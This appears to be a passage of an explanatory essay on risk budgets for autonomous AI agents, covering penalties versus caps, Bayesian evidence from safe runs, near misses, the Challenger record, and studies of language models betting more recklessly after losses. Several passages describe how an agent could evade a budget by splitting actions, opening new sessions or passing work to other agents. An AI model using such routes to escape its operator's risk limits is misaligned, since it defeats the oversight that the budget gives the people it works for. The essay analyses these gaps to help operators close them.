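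With η fixed, planners can work backwards from the end as usual. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) points out that this avoids overestimating the failure probability, which happens when planners add up the risks of separate steps. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) shows that, for any fixed η, at least one of the best policies involves no randomisation and depends only on the current state, as long as the state includes a yes-or-no record of whether the system has already failed.

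The planner finds the penalty η that matches a cap by raising η if the resulting plan exceeds the cap and lowering it if the plan is more cautious than necessary. Suppose the agent can make any of four optional changes.

| Change | Benefit | Risk | Benefit per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.2% | 60 |
| B | 9 | 0.3% | 30 |
| C | 6 | 0.5% | 12 |
| D | 3 | 0.3% | 10 |

The best plan under a 1% cap is to make changes A, B and C. Subtracting anywhere from 10 to 12 units for each percentage point of risk selects the same three changes, and is equivalent to counting a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 to 1,200 units.

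The penalty per unit of risk has to stay fixed, because recalculating it from a fresh cap amounts to resetting the budget. After A and B have succeeded, an operator who recalculates the penalty from the remaining 0.5% gets the same range as before, and the agent makes change C. But if the operator resets the cap to 1%, changes C and D together need only 0.8%. The cap then excludes nothing, so the matching penalty falls to zero and the agent makes all four changes, for a total risk of about 1.3%.

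### What a fixed price leaves open

A fixed penalty per unit of risk doesn't limit the total risk. If the agent gets a hundred opportunities to gain 3 units at a 0.2% risk, it takes them all, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. An expected-utility maximiser accepts this because each gain exceeds the expected loss. An operator who is alarmed by the 18% may have set the penalty too low, or may care about the total risk in a way that no fixed penalty can express.

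The agent takes all hundred steps if the penalty for risk is below 1,500 units and none if it is above, so raising the penalty doesn't give the operator a moderate total risk here. A 1% cap on total risk would let the agent take five steps and then stop. No fixed penalty can do this, because the sixth step is identical to the fifth and the agent has no reason to treat it differently.

A planner could meet the cap on average by taking all hundred steps with a probability of 5.5% and none otherwise, but this exploits the average in the same way as the earlier coin toss. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) warns that the best policies under a cap may deliberately fail in some runs to reduce the average cost. It adds that a constant penalty for failure doesn't solve the capped problem exactly or necessarily lead to sensible behaviour.

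The operator also has to decide how much benefit avoiding a catastrophe is worth. One approach is to ask how much benefit the operator would give up to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the answer is 1 unit, avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1,000 units. This assumes that a large enough gain can justify a small enough risk of any catastrophe, which follows from the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory.

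Some philosophers reject that axiom. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches (2021, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) defend a theory that ranks avoiding catastrophe above all ordinary benefits. An agent that followed it would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing the data if a riskless alternative existed. Stefánsson objects that such a theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health. A 1% cap differs from this theory because it allows some risk of catastrophe for the sake of ordinary benefits.

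Even a correctly chosen price may need to change as the work proceeds, because the loss from a catastrophe depends on how much of the job's benefit is still to come. Suppose losing the data does 1,000 units of harm and also ends the job. At the first of the hundred steps, the agent would also forfeit about 90 units of expected net benefit from the rest of the job, for a total loss of about 1,090. At the last step, the loss would be only 1,000. The agent can reasonably become slightly less cautious towards the end of the job, but only because a catastrophe would then forfeit less future benefit.

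Success can also justify more caution by raising the stakes. If the early changes go well and attract new customers, losing the data might do 2,000 units of harm. A 0.2% risk of losing it then carries an expected harm of 4 units, so the agent should refuse a step that gains only 3, even though it accepted identical steps before.

After bad luck, an agent that weighs options by a penalty on risk can always choose between them, even if they all exceed its remaining budget. They all did when the agent found the corrupted table. At 10 units per percentage point of risk, the penalty is 20 units for continuing, 15 for reversing the changes and 30 for leaving the database as it is, so the agent should reverse the changes unless continuing brings at least 5 more units of benefit.

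The same arithmetic can justify a very large risk. Suppose the corruption has brought down a service, and an emergency repair would gain 250 units but has a 20% chance of destroying the data. The expected loss is 200 units, so the agent goes ahead. A 1% conditional limit would forbid the repair. An operator who wants protection in every branch, however large the gain, can't rely only on weighing expected gains against expected losses.

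In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared prices and caps as ways to control pollution when the regulator doesn't know how much it will cost firms to reduce their emissions. A cap works better if each extra unit of pollution does much more harm than the last, and a price works better if the harm per unit stays roughly the same while the cost of reducing emissions rises steeply. An operator who doesn't know what opportunities an agent will find faces a similar choice. If a catastrophe would do a fixed amount of harm, each percentage point of risk adds the same expected harm, which favours a price on risk.

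A cap is more suitable if the harm rises sharply with the total risk, for example because an insurer withdraws its cover once the risk of a job exceeds 1%. A constant penalty per percentage point is then wrong. The operator could set a higher penalty for risk above 1%, but the agent would then need to know how much risk it had already run, because the simplification that Wang and Gros found for a constant penalty doesn't work for one that jumps at 1%.

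A cap also limits the damage when the operator underestimates how bad a loss would be. If losing the data would really do 10,000 units of harm and the operator has assumed 1,000, the agent still takes all hundred steps. Its expected loss is about 1,800 units, for at most 300 units of benefit. With a 1% cap, the expected loss would be at most 100 units.

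## When does an outcome show that the risk was misjudged?

An outcome shows that someone misjudged a risk if that outcome would have been much more likely under a different estimate. One success is weak evidence, because it is likely whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. A failure is a hundred times more likely at 10% than at 0.1%, so even one can change the estimate a lot.

Suppose the database agent gets a new task, merging duplicate customer accounts. Its script is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound script has a 0.1% chance of destroying an account on each run, and a faulty one has a 10% chance. The estimated risk of the first run is the average, 5.05%.

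The operator can revise this estimate with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each possibility by how likely the result would be if it were true, then rescaling so that the two add up to 100%. A safe run is 99.9% likely with a sound script and 90% likely with a faulty one, so after one safe run the chance that the script is faulty falls only from 50% to 47.4%.

| Runs so far | Chance the script is faulty | Estimated risk of the next run |
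|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.05% |
| One safe | 47.4% | 4.79% |
| Thirty safe | 4.2% | 0.51% |
| One failure | 99.0% | 9.90% |
| Thirty safe, then one failure | 81.4% | 8.16% |

A good outcome can therefore lower the estimated risk of the next run, but the last run's risk still counts against the budget. Suppose the cap on the chance of destroying any account is 10%. Subtracting 5.05% for the first run leaves 4.95%, so a second run at the same estimate wouldn't fit. If the first outcome lowers the estimate to 4.79%, the second run fits and leaves 0.16%, which is too little for a third run estimated at 4.54%.

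The operator could have calculated this in advance. Before the first run, the combined risk of two runs is 9.6%, because the two risks overlap and because an agent that gets through the first run is more likely to have a sound script.

The thirty safe runs are good evidence, but gathering evidence this way is dangerous. An operator who sets out to make thirty runs has a 49% chance of destroying at least one account. Operators who finish without destroying any have good reason to trust the script, since most faulty scripts fail within thirty runs. Running the script thirty times on a copy would be much better.

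### How many safe runs are enough

The operator got from 5.05% to 0.51% in thirty runs only by assuming that the risk was one of two values. Without that assumption, thirty safe runs show much less. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If the risk per run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n safe runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives approximately

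p = 3/n.

Thirty safe runs support an upper bound of about 10% on the risk per run, with 95% confidence, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe runs. The 95% means that if the risk were 0.1% or more, 3,000 safe runs in a row would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the risk is below 0.1% also depends on what the operator believed beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

A script whose risk is exactly 0.1% will almost always fail this test, because it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs safely. To pass three times out of four, a script needs a risk of about 0.01%. If one run fails, the operator needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the same bound.

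Bounding the risk of a rare catastrophe takes an impractical number of safe runs. A bound of one in a million requires three million safe runs, and the 1,000 collision-free trips that Huang and colleagues simulated for their truck could support a bound of only about 0.3%.

People can easily read too much into a short run of safe outcomes. According to NASA, before the Apollo fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts during a ground test, many people believed that pure oxygen was safe because the Mercury and Gemini programmes had used it without a fire. Those programmes had flown sixteen crewed missions. Even if Apollo had been identical to them, sixteen flights without a fire would have shown only that the risk was below about 17% per flight, at 95% confidence.

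### When a safe record misleads

Even a long record is weak evidence if the next run differs from the earlier ones. Three thousand safe merges of small accounts are a poor guide to the risk of merging large ones, and an agent with a new version of its underlying model is in some respects a new agent. The formula can't determine how much of the old record still applies, so the operator has to judge that.

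A record is also weaker evidence when its outcomes share a cause. If the danger comes from an overloaded server, 3,000 merges on one quiet afternoon are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Spreading the same 3,000 merges evenly over ten days would test more of what could go wrong.

Missing reports cause a similar problem. If staff report only half of the destroyed accounts, 3,000 runs without a reported loss support a bound of 0.2% rather than 0.1%. The error is larger if the worst runs go unreported, for example because the agent crashed before writing a log.

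Surveys can also understate a risk because they miss the companies it put out of business. Suppose 10% of companies lose all their data in some period, and 80% of those go out of business. A researcher who later surveys the remaining companies will find that only about 2% of them lost their data.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to human extinction in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Let P be the chance of a disaster, such as a huge asteroid impact, during some period, and Q the chance that it would leave nobody to study it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a disaster in their past is

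P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of killing everyone when it does, only 1.1% of the histories that leave survivors include the disaster. Survivors who estimated the risk by counting past disasters would therefore put it about nine times too low. The bias is worst for the most lethal disasters. Craters on the Moon can provide a partial check, because they would be there whether or not anyone on Earth survived.

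Critics accept the arithmetic but dispute how much it weakens survival as evidence of safety. In the merging example, suppose a failure would kill everyone who could record it. On one reading of the argument, anyone who looks back after thirty runs must see thirty safe ones, whatever the risk was, so the record is no evidence about the risk and the estimate should stay at 5.05%.

The critics reply that the observers might not have survived. A faulty script had only a 4.2% chance of leaving any observers after thirty runs, and a sound one had a 97% chance, so their survival is evidence that the script is sound, and the estimate should fall to 0.51% as usual. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

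In the 2023 essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Jessica Taylor argues that survival is evidence of safety even under the self-sampling assumption, by which people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers. The question is harder if there are many inhabited planets, because some survivors would then exist whichever estimate is right, and philosophers disagree about how to count them.

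I expect few operators to need an answer. The database operator will still be there to see it if the data are lost, so a safe run is ordinary evidence about the risk. The company survey is also simpler, because the researcher was never at risk and only drew a biased sample.

### How people read near misses

A near miss is a harmless outcome that could easily have been a disaster. A ledger of realised losses records it as zero, but it can be as informative as a failure. Suppose the merging script produces two near misses for every destroyed account, whether it is sound or faulty. A near miss then has a 0.2% chance with a sound script and a 20% chance with a faulty one. This is the same hundredfold difference as for a failure, so one near miss raises the estimated risk of failure from 5.05% to 9.9%. An operator who logs the near miss as a safe run lowers the estimate to 4.79%.

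People often judge a decision by its outcome. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or had a serious problem and escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

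In a second set of experiments, students operated a simulated Mars rover day by day and earned payoffs that depended on how it did. Dillon and Tinsley gave them estimates of the wheel damage they could expect. Students who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses made riskier choices, and the danger felt smaller to them even though they had the damage estimates.

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same pattern in household decisions. Participants who learned that they had escaped harm in earlier storms by luck were less willing to buy flood insurance, even those with a particular interest in natural disasters. In a second study they were also less willing to evacuate, and the effect persisted when the experimenters varied the stated probability of damage.

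These results could reflect a lower estimate of the danger or a greater willingness to take risks. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, tried to tell the two apart by measuring participants' willingness to take risks and their general optimism. A harmless near miss left willingness to take risks unchanged but made people more optimistic, and the optimism accounted for part of the drop in precautions. This suggests that the near miss changed people's beliefs rather than their willingness to take risks.

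In *Close encounters*, though, Dillon argues that an outcome changes people's sense of the danger, or of how bad the consequences would be, without changing their estimate of the probability. If so, telling them the correct probability may not help much.

A reminder of the harm that nearly happened does help. Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as disasters they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as disasters that almost happened. People with information about vulnerable near misses take more precautions than people with information about resilient ones. An operator could apply this by writing up each near miss as the accident it would have been with slightly worse luck.

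### The Challenger record

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's twenty-fifth flight, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident, and he added an appendix to its report in which he examined how NASA had estimated the risk.

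Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. By comparison, solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of about 2,900 flights, or roughly 1 in 24.

The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger could not settle the disagreement. They had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and almost a 100% chance if the managers were, so they were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

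Long before that, the O-rings had provided better evidence of the risk than the count of safe flights. They were not supposed to erode, but hot gas had damaged them on several missions. On one, it had eaten a third of the way through a ring, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, so officials couldn't infer safety from it. He compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

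The discussion on the evening before the launch also relied on selective data. The forecast was unusually cold, and engineers from the company that built the boosters worried that the O-rings would stiffen. People compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and found no clear pattern. According to the commission, including the undamaged flights made the pattern plain. Only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, against all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. The temperature at launch was 36°F, about 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, so the safe record also came from warmer conditions.

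The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the "normalization of deviance". When engineers first found damage in 1981, they investigated it and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. They then treated similar damage on later flights as expected. When worse damage appeared, they analysed it and widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan emphasises that the engineers mostly followed NASA's rules and that each step seemed reasonable at the time.

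In Vaughan's account, engineers came to believe that the joint was safe enough, and they also lowered their standard, accepting damage that they would once have treated as a reason to stop. Feynman also noticed the standard falling, as flight reviews gradually became less strict because earlier flights had taken the same risk. An operator can guard against lowering the standard by writing down, before the first run, which results would count as a warning.

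### Playing with the house's money

A past result can change how much risk people want even when it provides no information about the odds. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson asked participants to imagine that they had just won $30, then offered them a coin toss to win or lose $9. About 70% accepted. Only about 40% accepted the same toss when asked to imagine that they had just lost $30.

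The second result reversed when the gamble could recover the whole loss. After losing $30, about 60% preferred a one-in-three chance of winning $30 to a certain $10. Thaler and Johnson called this the break-even effect. They called the first result the house-money effect, after gamblers who treat their winnings as the casino's money. Participants knew the odds in every case, so both effects concern their appetite for risk.

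An operator who resets the database agent's budget because "we're ahead" is likewise treating a survived risk as winnings.

Evidence from real betting is mixed. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* followed individual horse-race bettors, who made riskier bets after gains and safer ones after losses. They also liked bets that would let them break even, but these weren't necessarily riskier. Appetite for risk is harder to isolate at a racetrack than in Thaler and Johnson's questions, because a bettor who has just won may also feel more confident about picking horses.

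Whether a loss feels final may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), the economist Alex Imas found that people took more risk after a loss on paper, which they could still hope to recover, but less after the money had changed hands.

### Language models after wins and losses

Language models also change their bets after wins and losses, though not always as people do. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so it lost 10% on average, and stopping at once would have left a model with the most money on average. Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and the model could choose any amount from $5 to $100 in the rest.

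When the models could choose their bet size, the share of the balance they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Some of this is an artefact, because a bet of constant size becomes a larger share of the balance after a loss, so fixed bets also showed a 10% rise. Lee and colleagues also counted every fall as zero, so a model that varied its bets at random would appear to raise them.

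The bankruptcies are firmer evidence. Each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of its games with fixed bets, but in 5% to 72% when it chose its bets. The larger maximum bet doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues retested three of the models with the same maximum in both versions of the game, and the models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

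Being able to change a bet after seeing the result seems to matter most. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, in 5% when it picked one stake at the start and kept it, and in 85% when it could pick a new stake each round. When it couldn't change its stake, it usually stopped at its first loss. This is an argument for setting the size of later steps in a risk budget before the earlier results arrive.

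Most of these findings concern the models' appetite for risk. The machine's odds never changed, and some of the prompts stated them. When a prompt didn't, a loss suggested that the odds were worse, which was a reason to bet less, so learning can't explain why the bets went up. But the models' written reasoning in the riskiest games also contained common errors about luck, such as the belief that a win was due, so mistaken estimates of the odds probably contributed.

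A second task isolated appetite for risk more cleanly. The models chose between gambles with known differences in variability, and the most and least variable had the same expected loss. Asking a model to set its own profit target raised the share of choices going to the most variable gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%. It also nearly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19% to 36%. In almost half of those games, the model raised its target as it played.

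All six models are now old, and most are small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value also narrowed the gap between chosen and fixed bets.

Walsh and Barkett tested whether language models share the human response to paper and final losses. They gave the models short stories about earlier gains and losses, then had them choose a stake of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a preferred level of risk, collecting more than 50,000 answers. The models' choices depended on how the story described the earlier result. But larger final losses led the models to bet more, whereas people in Imas's experiments became more cautious after final losses.

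The researchers then found a pattern of activity inside Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, that distinguished gains and losses on paper from final ones. Strengthening or weakening this pattern across 648 prompts did not change the typical bet. A monitor that detects how a model represents its past outcomes may therefore not predict how much risk the model will take next.

Instructions and personas can also affect how an agent responds to outcomes. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) put trading agents with strong or weak loss aversion into a simulated stock market and examined whether they kept their trading style after losses. Loss aversion influenced whether they did in all four models tested, though less consistently in DeepSeek. This finding is also about risk appetite, since the experiment set the agents' attitude to losses.

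### Agents that are close to running out

An agent can become more reckless after bad luck without making any error at all. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that must stop when its resources reach zero. It can't lose more than it has left. If b is the remaining amount and R is the reward from a step, which may be negative, the agent in effect receives

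max(−b, R).

In one example, a player has $1 and can choose between two coins on each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so on average it pays nothing. But a player with $1 can lose only $1, so if the gold coin loses, somebody else bears the other $9.

With three rounds to go, the best plan is to start with gold, which gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds to go, the player should start with silver, because bankruptcy would forfeit too many later rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of this result. Agents with little left tend to be cautious when they have a long future and reckless near the end, while agents with plenty left maximise expected reward.

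Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models. All five chose silver with ten rounds to go. With three rounds to go, the three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, chose gold, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. When prompted to answer quickly, the reasoning models switched to silver. The researchers present these answers as illustrations rather than statistics. The odds were in the prompt, so the models differed only in risk appetite. Here the more capable models took the greater risk because they had worked out that it was advantageous.

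A realised-loss ledger can create the same incentive. Suppose the database agent may lose ten records in all, has already lost nine, and has one change left. If the only consequence of exceeding the budget is that the job ends, the agent has no more reason to avoid a method that might destroy a thousand records than one that might destroy a single record. Sauté RL counters this incentive by penalising overruns. Where the agent's losses really are capped, Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that a harsher penalty for the bad outcome has no effect and the operator has to make the safe option more rewarding instead.

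## Over which actions and what period should one budget run?

One budget should cover all actions whose combined risk matters to the people exposed to it or to whoever is accountable for the harm. If it covers less, work that continues past the budget's limits starts again with a full budget, even though nobody decided to reset it.

Suppose the database operator keeps a charge ledger with a 1% cap, but the software starts a new ledger with each working session. The agent passes some of the changes to a second agent, which has its own 1% budget. The job runs into January, when annual budgets renew, and then moves on to another customer's data, for which the operator opens a separate account. The work can use up five budgets, and the chance of losing data somewhere can reach 4.9%, even though every ledger is correct.

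Starting a fresh budget is easier to defend for the second customer than for a new session, which doesn't make the data any safer. The second customer hasn't faced any risk yet, and it isn't obvious why work done for someone else should limit what the agent may do for them.

### The threshold puzzle

Some moral theories hold that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are always wrong. Their defenders have to say what to do when an act might be of that kind. If they forbid any act that has some chance of being so, people can hardly do anything, but if they require certainty, the rule almost never applies. One compromise is to forbid an act once the probability passes some threshold. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argued that using a threshold leads to contradictory advice.

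Tarsney retells their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers heading down a mountain on separate paths will each set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The marksman's moral theory requires shooting a skier who is killing deliberately but forbids shooting an innocent one who is unaware of the danger, and the marksman can't tell whether either skier is innocent. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of shooting an innocent skier is 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. If the shots are judged separately, the marksman should shoot each skier. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 15.4%, so if the shots are judged together, the marksman shouldn't shoot both.

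Jackson and Smith add that a very good marksman might hit both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 15.4% risk, so the threshold forbids it but allows killing the same two skiers with two bullets.

A cap on each action has the same fault. With a 1% cap per action, the database agent can't run a script that makes five changes at a combined risk of 4.4%. But it can get around the cap by making the same five changes separately, at a risk of 0.9% each.

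Tarsney accepts part of this but judges each choice separately, with no running total. The marksman can decide separately whether to shoot each skier, so there are two choices even if one bullet carries out both, and shooting both is permissible. But if the only available shot hits both skiers, the marksman has a single choice with a 15.4% risk and must let twenty people die, which Tarsney concedes is very counterintuitive.

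Tarsney also argues against keeping a total of past risks. If a person may take a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten others, then a thousand people in different places may each do so, even though the chance that at least one innocent person dies is 99.996%. Tarsney finds it implausible to forbid one person from taking the same thousand risks over a lifetime. That would deny them a risk that a stranger may take, only because they had used up more of a "moral risk budget".

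A charge ledger does this to an agent with little budget left. The objection is a good one if the ledger is meant to judge the agent's conduct. But the operator caps the total to limit losses, and for that purpose a thousand agents taking one risk each are as dangerous as one agent taking a thousand. An operator can therefore accept the equivalence but draw the opposite conclusion, and put all thousand agents on one account.

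### Counting by person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold by asking what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to their own 8% chance of being shot while innocent, which is below the threshold. Nobody can object to the 15.4% chance that at least one innocent skier is shot, because no individual faces that risk and the pair isn't a person with a claim of its own. The marksman may therefore shoot both, however many bullets that takes.

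This reply works less well when all the risks fall on the same person. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each needing a different drug that might harm her. If each drug has a 4% chance of harming her and acceptable risk is capped at 10%, a doctor may give any one of them, but all three together carry an 11.5% risk. Since there is only one patient, looking at individuals doesn't settle whether the doctor should judge the three treatments separately or as a single course.

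*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) takes a different approach, using ordinary expected utility theory to defend the view that saving a life matters more than sparing any number of people a mild headache. The version in Lee-Stronach's thesis needs no threshold. Each extra headache cured adds less value than the last, so the total approaches a ceiling but never reaches it. Suppose the ceiling is 10 units and saving a life is also worth 10. A donation with a 1% chance of saving a life is then worth 0.1 units. If the same money would certainly cure enough headaches to be worth 5 units, the donor should cure the headaches.

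Now the donor receives the same sum again. If both sums belong to one account, the headaches already cured still count, and a second round of cures is worth only about 0.001 units, so the donor should try to save the life. If the second sum starts a new account, the second round of cures is worth 5 units, as before, and the donor should cure more headaches.

Both simple rules give bad results. If the count restarts with every choice, giving the money in instalments is worth more than giving it all at once, even though it cures the same headaches. If the count never restarts, the donor has to include headaches cured long ago that have no bearing on the present choice.

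Lee-Stronach tentatively suggests looking at the person with the strongest claim, here the one who might die. While the same person is waiting for help, each decision to pass them over adds to the neglect, even if the money cures different people's headaches each time. The neglect is counted from zero again when somebody else's life is at stake.

Lee-Stronach discusses whom to help rather than whom to endanger, but the idea carries over fairly naturally to risk budgets. Each customer whose data are at risk has a separate account, which doesn't restart with a new session, a second agent, a new group of beneficiaries or a new calendar year. The same rule covers the patient, since all three drugs count against one limit.

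### When different people face the later risks

Giving each person a separate budget doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent works for a hundred customers and takes a 0.9% risk of losing each one's data, it stays within each customer's 1% budget. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one customer loses their data is about 60%.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the operator owes people. It might owe a duty to each particular customer, none of whom faces a risk above 0.9%, or a duty not to destroy anybody's data, in which case the 60% risk is the relevant one. Lee-Stronach thinks moral theories have to choose between these readings case by case. Particular people matter when some of them might bear an unfair share of the risk. When a danger is spread evenly over a population, as with a nuclear disaster, an official may reasonably care only about the chance that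 it happens at all.

An operator can set one risk limit for each customer and another for all customers together, for example 1% for each and 5% for all hundred. With only the overall limit, the agent could expose one customer to the entire 5% risk.

Suppose the agent has taken a 0.8% risk with the first customer's data and nothing went wrong. The second customer's limit is 1% if each customer has a separate budget, and 0.2% if they share a single 1% budget. These limits would not change if the first customer had lost all their data and the work had continued, so under either method one customer's outcome doesn't affect another's limit.

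If realised losses from all customers count against one shared budget, the first customer's good luck exposes the second to more risk and gives them nothing in return. For example, if the operator tolerates ten lost records in total and the first customer loses none, all ten can still be lost from the second customer's data. Fewer could be lost if the first customer had already lost some.

The same thing can happen with Google's error budgets, although there is otherwise a good reason to let luck affect them. In the earlier example, a team had no outages for ten days and kept all 43.2 minutes of permitted downtime for the other twenty. A customer who joined on day eleven could get only 99.85% availability instead of the promised 99.9%, because they missed the ten days without downtime.

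If the two databases are similar, the first customer's safe outcome may lower the estimated risk of the next change, but it doesn't raise the second customer's limit.

### One user or thousands

People who are responsible for different numbers of choices may reasonably want an agent to treat the same risk differently. An artificial agent that can't bear responsibility itself acts on behalf of some human, and it is often unclear which one. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The artificial agent might represent a "low-level" agent, such as the owner of one self-driving car, or a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator who decides how thousands of cars behave.

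In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average, 1.5 rather than 1, but Thoma expects many human coordinators to choose the first and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

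The cautious policy looks hard to justify when a designer has to make a hundred such decisions at once. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

In Thoma's other case, the car itself imposes the risk. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian who might stumble into the road, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, and the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%.

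Designers commonly program agents to maximise the expected value of some measure of success, which makes the agents neutral about risk. Thoma points out that this implicitly adopts the high-level view. An agent meant to represent its user may need to be more cautious, perhaps with a setting that users can adjust.

Both answers have drawbacks. Letting each car copy its owner's caution almost certainly leads to more deaths overall. Making every car neutral about risk forces owners to live with choices they would have rejected, and gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma doesn't think designers can avoid the problem by saying that everyone shares responsibility, because they still have to decide which way to program the car.

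The difference also affects which harms count as catastrophes. For one customer, losing the database is a catastrophe with a 1% chance. A company that runs 10,000 independent jobs like this will almost certainly lose about 100 databases, and it can budget for those losses much as Google budgets for downtime. A budget that suits the company may therefore leave out the harm each customer most wants to prevent.

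Thoma's figures hold only if the outcomes are independent. If the rescue centre's software misjudges every accident of the second type in the same way, a hundred calls might amount to a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The designer then faces the coordinator's gamble on a larger scale, and repetition no longer makes the risky policy safe. Copies of the same AI agent are especially likely to make the same mistakes, so someone who oversees thousands of them has reason to be more cautious than if their outcomes were independent.

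### Charges that don't depend on how the agent splits its work

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) describes an insurance contract with an underwriting boundary, which states which actions share an account. The boundary might combine a legal entity, a rolling time period, a category of action and a currency. For example, one account might cover all the dollar refunds a company's agents have issued over the past thirty days.

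The charge for each action with outside effects is its estimated risk minus the risk of a safe default. The default might be saving a draft instead of sending an email, or preparing a payment for a person to approve instead of paying an invoice. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, because an operator who could choose them afterwards would pick whichever made the charge smallest. An action that lowers risk has a charge of zero and doesn't add to the budget.

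When the database agent found the corrupted table, continuing the changes and reversing them were both less risky than leaving the database alone. If risk is measured from a default of leaving things alone, neither option uses any of the budget, so the agent can act even when it has no budget left. But the budget gives it no reason to choose the safer of the two.

To stop agents from saving money by splitting their work, Chen bases the charge on the total exposure E that has built up inside the boundary. A function Φ gives the total charge for any level of exposure, and an action that adds ΔE pays the difference:

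charge = Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E).

Suppose exposure is the value of refunds in thousands of dollars and Φ(E) is E² dollars. One refund of $10,000 is charged $100. Ten refunds of $1,000 are charged $1, $3, $5 and so on up to $19, which also totals $100. The intermediate terms always cancel, so the total charge depends only on the starting and final exposure. Chen calls this the no-splitting theorem.

If the agent opens a new session for each refund and every session starts from zero exposure, the ten refunds cost $1 each, or $10 in all. Chen notes that the theorem applies only within one boundary, so it doesn't prevent this. An operator might escape that boundary by starting new sessions, working through other agents or companies, or relabeling the same action. The contract has to close these gaps, for example by combining the accounts of companies under common control and linking similar categories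 of action.

The theorem also assumes that the system can observe all the exposure and updates it before calculating how much of the budget the next action uses. Otherwise, if two agents request refunds at the same moment, the system might deduct the amount for the first refund both times.

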